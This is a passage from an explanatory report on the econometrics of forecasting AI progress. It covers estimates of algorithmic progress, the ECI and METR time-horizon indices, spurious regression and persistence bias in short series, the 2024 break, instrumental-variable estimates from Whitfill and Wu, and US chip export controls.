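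By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Ho and colleagues warn that developers introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time, so their contributions are hard to separate. Models with unusual amounts of compute for their year help most in separating them, and *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the same point when discussing an earlier study of image recognition. Such models are scarce because few people try to make new methods work well on small budgets.

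The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use. The feedback problem therefore also arises within a single company. If developers with better algorithms train on more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a developer lead the market with less data, the regression overestimates progress.

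Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. With true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Some evidence supports a negative correlation. In controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the rate of progress, that rate could be about nine times too high. If so, a reported halving every year would be a halving every nine years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

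### Progress that depends on scale

The discussion so far has assumed that an algorithmic improvement saves everyone the same percentage of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first removed recent improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

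They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The efficiency gain from inventing the transformer therefore grows as developers use more compute.

When extrapolated to the compute used for notable models in 2023, the switch to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. The total reduction from all sources is a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012, and these two changes account for 88% of it in log terms. At a much smaller scale, the total could be as low as a factor of 20.

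One old invention can therefore look like steady progress. Suppose the saving from an invention grows with the 0.35th power of compute, and compute grows 4.1 times a year. The measured saving then grows by about 64% a year, even if nobody invents anything else. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger modern transformers gains 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over a slightly simpler transformer. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the baseline method and the amount of compute.

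The historical data cannot settle whether this account is right. Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, but had too few examples at different scales to test the idea. The weakness of the experiments, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that they require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the networks by 25%, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain.

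The disagreement greatly affects how much a compute cap would be expected to slow progress. Suppose training compute has been growing 4.8 times a year and a cap freezes it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2.1 each year regardless of scale, effective compute (compute times the algorithmic saving) keeps growing at 32% of its former rate in log terms. If 88% of that saving depends on growing compute, effective compute grows at only 4% of its former rate, unless someone finds another invention as important as the transformer.

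### Newer estimates and the role of data

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for model development as a whole that range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived the lowest from time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The highest is the best guess of Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI article. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and the error ranges of the published estimates he reviewed together run from 1.1 to 300. He accepts that Whitfill's objection may be devastating for his own earlier result.

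Ho has evidence for rapid progress beyond a single regression. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. He also observes that capability had recently improved without much growth in training compute. If so, time and compute are becoming less correlated, and algorithms whose benefits grow with scale cannot explain the improvement.

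He considers better training data a more likely explanation. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. In a regression on compute and release date, a gain like this looks like progress over time, although it required earlier spending on the larger model.

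Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models. A forecaster who measures only compute will also count the gains from this data as algorithmic progress and expect them to continue even if funding stops. Total spending on research and training would include these costs, but developers publish too little about them to build a long time series.

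## Short series that trend and break

To estimate how spending and capability affect each other, a forecaster needs a long run of matching values for both, but the existing series cover only a few years.

| Series | Start and frequency | Length of the record | Estimated or filled in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2019, whenever METR tests a model | 22 models by May 2026, plus 3 from an older version | Human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks | METR |
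| ECI of the best model | March 2023, at each release | 18 records by June 2026 | Every value except the two that fix the scale | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | 1950, at each release (current trend from 2020) | More than 3,700 models, most of them far from the frontier | Uncertain for leading models since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023, quarterly at best | At most 15 quarters | The quarters of 2023, for which the figure is a yearly total | Epoch AI |
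| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Long before the AI boom, quarterly | Dozens of quarters | The share that goes to AI | Company accounts |

The series for the largest single data centre is even shorter. It begins in August 2024 and had covered only about three doublings by June 2026.

The ECI provides few data points for fitting trends. Epoch AI fits one trend to 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to 10 record-setting models of the older kind. Only 18 of these 23 models beat every earlier model of either kind. OpenAI made 13 of the 18, Anthropic three and Google two, so a series that matches one company's records to its own spending is often too short to use. The records also arrive at irregular intervals. No model beat GPT-4 during the last three quarters of 2023, so a forecaster who wants quarterly data must repeat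 GPT-4's score or draw a line to the next record, and neither method adds information.

Successive observations also contain overlapping information. A quarterly series that begins in 2020 has 28 values at the end of 2026. If nine-tenths of each quarter's deviation from trend carries over to the next, the series gives an estimate of the average deviation about as precise as one from two independent observations.

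### Faults in the capability indices

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. This property comes from the logistic formula that converts benchmark scores into capability. Another S-shaped curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, so progress that is steady on one scale could be accelerating on the other.

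The choice of scale affects how large a gain in the time horizon looks. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress combined, but on a log scale it was a little over one doubling. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points, so a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon describe much the same progress. A forecaster can convert an elasticity from one index to the other only while that correspondence holds.

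Human completion times are another source of error. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. When no attempt succeeded and its researchers had to estimate the time, 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

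Growth rates are more reliable than levels, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth rate too, but this has not been tested.

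The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who joined the old and new series without adjustment would mistake some of the effect of changing the tasks for a change in AI progress.

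Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. METR's suite in early 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the horizons of the best models depended on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Giving Opus 4.6 a perfect score on every task shorter than 15 minutes also lowered its horizon, from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without the failures on easy tasks.

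An index near its ceiling can miss progress that developers have paid for, and a regression then understates the effect of recent spending. METR has responded with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The added tasks extend the scale but also change the mix of skills it measures.

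Series of record-setting models are biased upward, because a model enters the series when its measured score is the highest so far, which is more likely if the measurement error is positive. ECI intervals for recent leading models usually extend 2 to 3 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. Among five equally good models, the best measured score would then be 1.7 points too high on average, and among twenty it would be 2.8 points too high. A growing number of releases could therefore add about a point to the trend over several years. That is small compared with recent growth of 14 points a year, but not compared with the quarterly fluctuations that a forecaster hopes to use to learn about feedback.

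It is harder to decide whether a series should include unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, counting some that the company had not released. Anthropic's own earlier figure, which left out the newest of these, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Investors outside the company could respond only to what they had seen or heard about, so the series that best measures technical progress may be the wrong one for measuring their response.

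Some critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything of practical importance. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to its contrived tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Forecasters can still predict the time horizon, but customers pay for useful work. If the time horizon grows faster than usefulness, spending will seem to respond less and less to capability even though customers and investors have not changed their behaviour.

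### Trends, random walks and spurious regression

Even with perfect measurements, the investment and capability series would both rise over time. Such series are non-stationary, which means that their mean or variance changes. This can happen in two simple ways, which have different consequences for forecasts.

A trend-stationary series fluctuates around a fixed line:

Cₜ = a + g × t + eₜ

eₜ = ρ × eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

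Here e is the deviation from the line, ε is a new shock each period, and ρ is the persistence, the fraction of a deviation that remains one period later. If ρ is below 1, every deviation eventually fades. A company produces such a deviation when it releases one model three months early and the next on schedule.

If ρ equals 1, the series has a unit root, and deviations never fade:

Cₜ = g + Cₜ₋₁ + εₜ

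In a random walk with drift, which has a unit root, shocks are permanent. A training method that raises capability once and stays in use is one example. This model and one in which capability returns to a known trend can have the same average growth but very different uncertainty. Twenty quarters ahead, the accumulated shocks in the random walk have 20 times the variance of a single shock. If deviations from the known trend have a persistence of 0.9, the multiple levels off at 5.3 as the horizon grows.

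Unit roots also produce spurious regressions between unrelated series. Granger and Newbold (1974) showed this by simulation in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. They generated random walks of 50 periods with independent shocks and regressed one on up to five others. They repeated each experiment 100 times and counted how often a standard test at the 5% level found a relationship. A valid test would have found one about five times.

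| Unrelated explanatory series | False findings, levels | Average adjusted R², levels | False findings, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains, here adjusted for the number of explanatory series. The tests fail because they treat each period as independent evidence, when most of each value carries over from the previous one. In a similar simulation with one explanatory series, Granger and Newbold found that a t-statistic, the ratio of a slope to its standard error, had to exceed 11.2 to be significant, instead of the usual threshold of about 2.

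Regressions can suggest a false relationship even when the series have no exact unit root. Two unrelated series with 20 observations each and a persistence of 0.9 have an average R² of 0.47. The simulated random walks had no drift, whereas AI spending and capability have both grown rapidly, so a regression of one on the other would fit well even if neither affected the other.

Strong positive correlation between a regression's successive errors is a warning sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this, and is near 2 if successive errors are unrelated and near 0 if each is almost the same as the last. In the simulations with one explanatory series, it averaged 0.32 for regressions on levels and 2.00 for regressions on changes. Granger and Newbold conclude that a low value means the equation is wrong, however high its R².

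### What differencing removes, and what it leaves

Granger and Newbold provisionally advised taking first differences, which means regressing the change in one series on the change in the other. The change in a random walk is the new shock, so the observations become independent and the standard tests work again. They give a real example with about as many observations as an AI forecaster might have. A regression of British consumption on two other economic series for 1947–1962 had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

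Differencing keeps a forecaster from finding a false relationship between unrelated series, but it does not remove the bias that feedback causes when the series are related. In the worked example, both equations hold for changes as well as levels, so if the two shocks are independent random walks, the slope estimated from changes is still 0.79 instead of the correct 0.5.

Differencing also makes measurement errors more important. If the errors in two ECI scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1, while the average quarterly gain is only about 3.5 points. Some of the error may cancel because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, but quarterly changes remain much noisier than the long-run trend. Spending commitments for data centres, by contrast, may rise so smoothly for years that their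 changes vary too little to estimate a slope. The same lack of variation can leave a forecaster with weak instruments, meaning variables that barely shift spending.

Finally, differencing discards any information about how the levels of the two series relate. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. For example, capability and spending might each wander without limit while capability minus half of spending, both in logs, kept returning to the same value. A regression in levels is then not spurious. In a long sample it estimates the long-run relation accurately, even though spending is endogenous, because the permanent movements in the series become much larger than the temporary ones.

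In the worked example, cointegration avoids the feedback problem only if funding shocks are permanent and capability shocks are temporary. Capability minus 0.5 times spending is then stationary, and regressing capability on spending gives the true effect of 0.5. If capability shocks are permanent and funding shocks are temporary, the stationary combination is spending minus 0.8 times capability, and the same regression gives 1.25, the reciprocal of the investors' response. If both kinds of shock are permanent, the series are not cointegrated. Better training methods tend to stay in use, so a forecaster has no good reason to assume that capability shocks are temporary.

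Granger and Newbold suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, because they did not think differencing would solve every problem. For AI, a large disagreement between the two sets of results would be informative, but agreement would not rule out feedback between investment and capability.

### Why shocks seem to fade too quickly

The right treatment depends on persistence, which short series measure badly. A forecaster normally estimates it with an autoregression, a regression of a series on its own previous value. Suppose that the true persistence of a capability shock is 0.9 and there are 28 quarters of data. A standard approximation for the average error is:

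bias = −(1 + 3ρ) / n = −(1 + 3 × 0.9) / 28 = −0.13

The average estimate is therefore about 0.77, which shortens the estimated half-life of a shock (the time until half of it has gone) from 6.6 quarters to 2.6.

The bias arises because the forecaster must estimate the series' average from the same few observations. A persistent shock can keep the series high for much of the record, which raises the estimated average and makes the series seem to return to normal sooner than it does. Estimating a trend as well lets the fitted line follow the shocks more closely. The approximate bias becomes −(2 + 4ρ) / n, or −0.20, which reduces the average estimate of ρ to 0.70 and the corresponding half-life to 1.9 quarters.

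This matters for feedback because the loop is slow. One pass through it takes roughly eight quarters if the data centre already exists, and 43% of the original shock remains after that time. The estimate of 0.77 implies that only 12% remains. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would conclude that a capability advance had mostly disappeared by the time the resulting investment produced a new model, and might credit the investment with gains that came from the original advance.

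Adding the bias back helps on average but makes the estimate more variable. With 28 quarters, the first formula would turn any estimate above 0.86 into a corrected value above 1, which implies that shocks grow over time. Bayesian vector autoregressions use another remedy, a prior that favours plausible values.

The shortage of data also weakens tests for a unit root. The null hypothesis of the Dickey–Fuller test is that the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks last forever. The test rejects this only if the estimated persistence is far enough below 1, which for a trending series of 28 quarters means below roughly 0.4. If the true persistence is 0.9, so that a shock has a half-life of 6.6 quarters, estimates that low are rare, and the test rejects a unit root only slightly more often than it would if there were one.

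Cointegration tests are even weaker. The simplest one fits a line between the two series and then tests its errors for a unit root. Least squares makes those errors as small as possible, so they can look stationary by accident, and stronger evidence is required to reject a unit root. With about 30 observations, failure to find cointegration is weak evidence that it is absent. Converting the same seven years into monthly data would not help much, because the test relies on deviations from trend fading over time, and seven years contain few of those episodes at any frequency.

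### The break in 2024

All these methods assume that one set of equations describes the whole record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether capability had instead begun to grow faster. It used four measures: the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed a break, one by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and the other by choosing a break date automatically. The remaining five curved upwards at various rates, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early part of the record and comparing its predictions with the later data, then adding one observation and repeating.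 It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

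The results held whether Epoch AI used record-setting models, all major releases or daily values. The evidence for the form of the acceleration is weaker, because some fits started from only four or five observations and several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to fit reasoning models with a separate line.

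Estimates of the break's size and date have varied. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that ECI growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, and found that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The version with data to September 2026 gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower line from February 2025 gives an ECI of 147 in early December 2026. The faster line gives 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. At about 5 points per doubling, the gap corresponds to more than four doublings of the time horizon.

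Part of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests. The ECI and the time horizon both combine easy tests with harder ones, and if the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress can seem to speed up when models reach them. The ECI allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction relies on the logistic formula. METR's model has a slope for each AI model but not for each task. Agreement between the two indices is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears, especially because most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

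Anthropic's apparent acceleration from October 2025 would be a second break. METR gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, but according to Infobae, METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even if the estimate is right, a year of faster growth at one company adds very few observations for estimating a new set of equations.

### How a break imitates feedback

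A break in both series can look like feedback even if neither affects the other. Suppose quarterly growth in spending and quarterly growth in capability fluctuate independently, each with a variance of 1. Halfway through a record of 28 quarters, average growth in both rises by 2 units for unrelated reasons. A regression of capability growth on spending growth then gives a slope of 0.5, because the break raises their covariance from 0 to 1 and the variance of spending growth from 1 to 2.

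Using delayed values doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster predicts each growth rate from the other's value in the previous quarter, the slope is 0.46 in both directions. In a vector autoregression, where each variable depends on past values of both, all four slopes are 0.31. Spending and capability would each seem to raise the other a quarter later, although the example contains no causal link. Differencing both series has not helped either, because the break is in their growth rates.

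The opposite error is also possible. If the feedback strengthens as AI takes over more research, the growth rate will rise gradually, and a model with one break may fit that rise well. The forecaster would then assume that growth had settled at a new, faster rate when it was still accelerating. Epoch AI found that upward curves and broken lines predict about equally well, so we can't yet tell from the capability data which description is right.

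The actual timing of AI investment makes the problem harder. Epoch AI reports that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023 and has been slower since 2024. A regression that compares the two series within the same year would therefore tend to show capability accelerating as chip growth slowed. If the regression allows for a delay of about a year, the surge in chips comes just before the surge in capability, as it would if the chips caused it. But the surge in capability could instead have come from the invention of reasoning models and followed the surge in chips by coincidence, and each series has only one surge to compare.

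A forecaster can give each period its own average growth rate, which brings the false slopes in the artificial example back to zero. In the AI record, the same step would also remove any real effect the 2023 surge had on capability, leaving only the fluctuations within each period as evidence. The ECI has just 10 record-setting models on one side of the break and 13 on the other.

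## Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, can remove the bias that feedback causes, which differencing the data and allowing for breaks do not. It is a recorded variable that picks out changes in spending unrelated to how good the models were.

### How an instrument works

An instrument must be relevant, meaning that it shifts spending. It must also satisfy exclusion, meaning that it is unrelated to every other influence on capability and so can affect capability only through spending. The forecaster can test relevance with data but usually has to argue for exclusion, because nobody observes the capability shock u.

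In the worked example, suppose that part of the funding shock v comes from a tax credit, Z, which a government grants in some years and not in others for reasons unrelated to AI. After the feedback has worked through, each unit of credit raises spending by 1.67 and capability by 0.83. The instrumental-variables estimate is the ratio of the two responses:

estimate = covariance of C and Z / covariance of S and Z = 0.83 / 1.67 = 0.5

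This is the true effect, whereas a regression of C on S gives 0.79. Feedback enlarges both responses in the same proportion, so it cancels out. Economists call the regression of spending on the instrument the first stage, and the regression of capability on the instrument the reduced form.

Two-stage least squares gives the same estimate in two steps. The forecaster first regresses spending on the credit and keeps the predicted values, which vary only with the credit. The forecaster then regresses capability on these predicted values and gets a slope of 0.5. With several instruments, the first step combines them into one prediction of spending.

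Small failures of exclusion can bias the estimate a lot. If the credit also pays for university research that raises capability directly by 0.1 per unit of credit, the estimate becomes 0.56. If the credit had the same direct effect but only a tenth of its effect on funding, the estimate would be 0.83, which is worse than the estimate from plain regression.

### Whitfill and Wu's regressions

Whitfill and Wu made one of the few attempts to use an instrument with data from AI companies. In their study of whether compute can replace researchers, they fitted this equation to 27 firm-years:

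ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and AI models that do the work of researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute would limit research however many AI researchers were added.

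This equation describes how a company divides its research budget. It contains no measure of capability, so even a perfect estimate of σ would not give the effect of spending on capability.

Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages in each company's location, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument for w / r to guard against common causes such as better research methods. They argue that the instrument is relevant because AI companies must compete with other local employers for workers. They also argue that the exclusion restriction holds because local wages are unlikely to affect how a global AI company does its research, except through the cost of labour.

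They estimated two versions, a baseline that uses the equation above and a frontier-experiments version that adds the log of training compute, on the theory that researchers need to run experiments close in size to the latest models. Both versions let the average differ by company.

| | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| σ by least squares (standard error) | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
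| σ with the instrument (standard error) | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| First-stage F | 124.9 | 9.9 |

The first-stage F measures how strongly the instrument predicts relative prices. It is the first-stage slope divided by its standard error, with the result squared.

The two versions imply opposite conclusions because they use the prices of different things. Suppose the price of compute halves in a year while the largest training runs grow fivefold. A given calculation then costs half as much, but an experiment the size of the latest model costs 2.5 times as much. If companies also shift their budgets from staff to compute, then in the baseline they are moving toward something that has become cheaper. In the frontier-experiments version, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, as they would if researchers could not replace it.

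### One-third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this ratio on a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024.

In the frontier-experiments version, this puts training compute on both sides of the equation. With T for training compute and δ for its coefficient, the equation becomes:

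ln T − ln 3 − ln H = constant + σ × ln(w / r) + δ × ln T

Moving ln T to the right-hand side changes δ but not σ, so the estimate of σ is the coefficient on relative prices, with the sign reversed, from a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. A σ of 0.13 means only that, at a given level of training compute, 1% higher relative wages went with 0.13% fewer employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant, and that it could make this estimate badly wrong.

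They also suggest testing the baseline by adding training compute, which should not change the estimate of σ if the baseline is correct. The imputed data cannot support this test. Research compute is imputed as a fixed fraction of training compute, so adding training compute would change the estimate even if the baseline were correct.

In the baseline, a wrong fraction doesn't bias the estimate of σ as long as the fraction stays constant, because the error affects only the constant term. But if the fraction changed so that research compute grew by an extra 1% for each 1% rise in relative wages, the true σ would be higher by 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which implies a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. The two figures may define training differently, but such a wide gap makes a constant fraction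 hard to defend.

The baseline is also sensitive to other choices. The least-squares estimate of σ falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

The baseline's F of 124.9 probably overstates the instrument's strength too. Most of the change in relative prices came from the falling price of compute, which local wages do not influence. If local wages rose steadily over the same years, they would predict the price ratio well even if they had little effect on it. The drop in F to 9.9 fits this explanation, since training compute also trends upward and would absorb much of the shared trend.

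### Four companies

Whitfill and Wu cluster their standard errors by company, which allows a company's errors to be correlated across years. This method works well only with many clusters. With four, it usually produces standard errors that are too small, especially when the clusters are as unequal as these, because DeepMind has 11 years of data and DeepSeek has two. Whitfill and Wu also report standard errors from simulations for the least-squares estimates, and these are roughly twice as large.

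A partial remedy is to calculate confidence intervals with a multiplier of 3.18, which suits four clusters, instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% interval for the baseline estimate of 2.77 then widens from [2.2, 3.4] to [1.8, 3.8], which is still above 1. The interval for the frontier-experiments estimate widens from [−0.6, 0.9] to [−1.1, 1.3], so it no longer rules out substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu say they are still thinking about better instruments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and would prefer an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

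### Weak instruments

If an instrument is weak, the first-stage slope is close to zero and poorly measured, so dividing by it gives erratic results.

A weak instrument also biases the estimates toward the least-squares answer. In a short record, the instrument will have some accidental correlation with the capability shock u. Because u affects both spending and capability, this correlation enters both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, and a weak instrument adds little information to outweigh it. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, work out the extreme case of an instrument that has no effect on the supposed cause. In the worked example, the median estimate from such an instrument would be 0.79. A forecaster could mistake this agreement with least squares for evidence that feedback had not biased the least-squares estimate.

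Many researchers trust an instrument if its first-stage F is above 10. As *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) explains, this rule of thumb comes from a 1997 paper by Staiger and Stock. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, show that it is too lenient for confidence intervals. In the worst case, a researcher who follows it and uses the usual multiplier of 1.96 will find a false effect 11.3% of the time instead of 5%. To guarantee 5%, the researcher needs an F above 104.7 or a larger multiplier:

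| First-stage F | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.66 |
| 6.25 | 4.92 |
| 9 | 3.65 |
| 16 | 2.80 |
| 49 | 2.16 |
| Above 104.7 | 1.96 |

Lee and colleagues applied both standards to results from 57 papers in the *American Economic Review*. Among results that had passed both the F test and the usual significance test, about half lost their significance under the 104.7 threshold and about a fifth under the sliding scale in the table. For Whitfill and Wu's F of 9.9, the multiplier is about 3.5, and the interval for σ runs from −1.2 to 1.5 without adjusting for the small number of companies.

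Angrist and Kolesár are less worried, because the worst case arises only if the unexplained part of the outcome is almost perfectly correlated with the unexplained part of the supposed cause. If that correlation is below 0.76, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however weak the instrument, because the standard error grows along with the bias. In three well-known studies they examined, the correlation never exceeded 0.47. In the worked example it is 0.62, so the usual intervals would be only slightly too narrow. In real AI data, it could be higher if most of the unexplained movement in spending came from news about capability.

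They also warn against discarding an instrument because its F is low. A weak instrument can pass such a screen when it correlates strongly by chance with the other influences on spending, and the estimate is most biased in those samples. Checking only that the first-stage slope has the expected sign roughly halves the bias and leaves the accuracy of the intervals almost unchanged.

The Anderson–Rubin test avoids the problem. To test whether the effect of spending is 0.5, the forecaster calculates C − 0.5 × S for each period and checks whether the result is correlated with the instrument. If 0.5 is the true effect, the result is u, which is uncorrelated with a valid instrument. The confidence interval is the set of values that pass this test. The interval is reliable even if the instrument is weak, but it can then be infinitely wide. Lee and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the published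 regressions in their sample reported this test.

An AI forecaster would have trouble reaching any of these thresholds. With 28 quarters of data and an instrument that accounts for a tenth of the movement in spending around its trend, the expected F is about 4. The instrument would have to account for about a quarter of the movement to raise the expected F to 10, and nearly four-fifths to raise it to 104.7.

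In the worked example, an instrument that accounts for a tenth of the movement would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.28. The usual 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 1.05, which includes both zero, meaning no effect, and the biased slope of 0.79. Persistent shocks would make the interval wider.

### Price shocks measure the effect of compute

Most of the possible instruments for AI spending work by changing the price or supply of compute, which is a problem if the forecaster wants to estimate the effect of spending. Suppose that 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%. If chips become 1% more expensive and developers keep their budgets fixed, compute falls by about 1% and capability by 0.5%, but spending does not change. Dividing the change in capability by the change in spending would mean dividing by zero, while dividing by the change in compute gives the correct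 0.5. Forecasters can therefore use price and supply shocks to estimate the effect of compute, but they need a separate forecast of prices to convert spending into compute.

### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and in early 2025 it extended licensing to more countries to reduce smuggling. Policy later loosened. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that a decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. Because the policy has both tightened and loosened, it is easier to distinguish from a trend.

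The controls appear to be relevant. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in 2026, Feith puts American chip output for the year at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. He also says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their plans. However, smuggling weakens the effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes it as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged transit points.

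Smuggling also distorts the data, because companies that use smuggled chips have a reason to hide them. Recorded compute could therefore fall by more than actual compute after a control takes effect, which would make the estimated effect of compute too small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, but finds little effect on the coverage of its own database.

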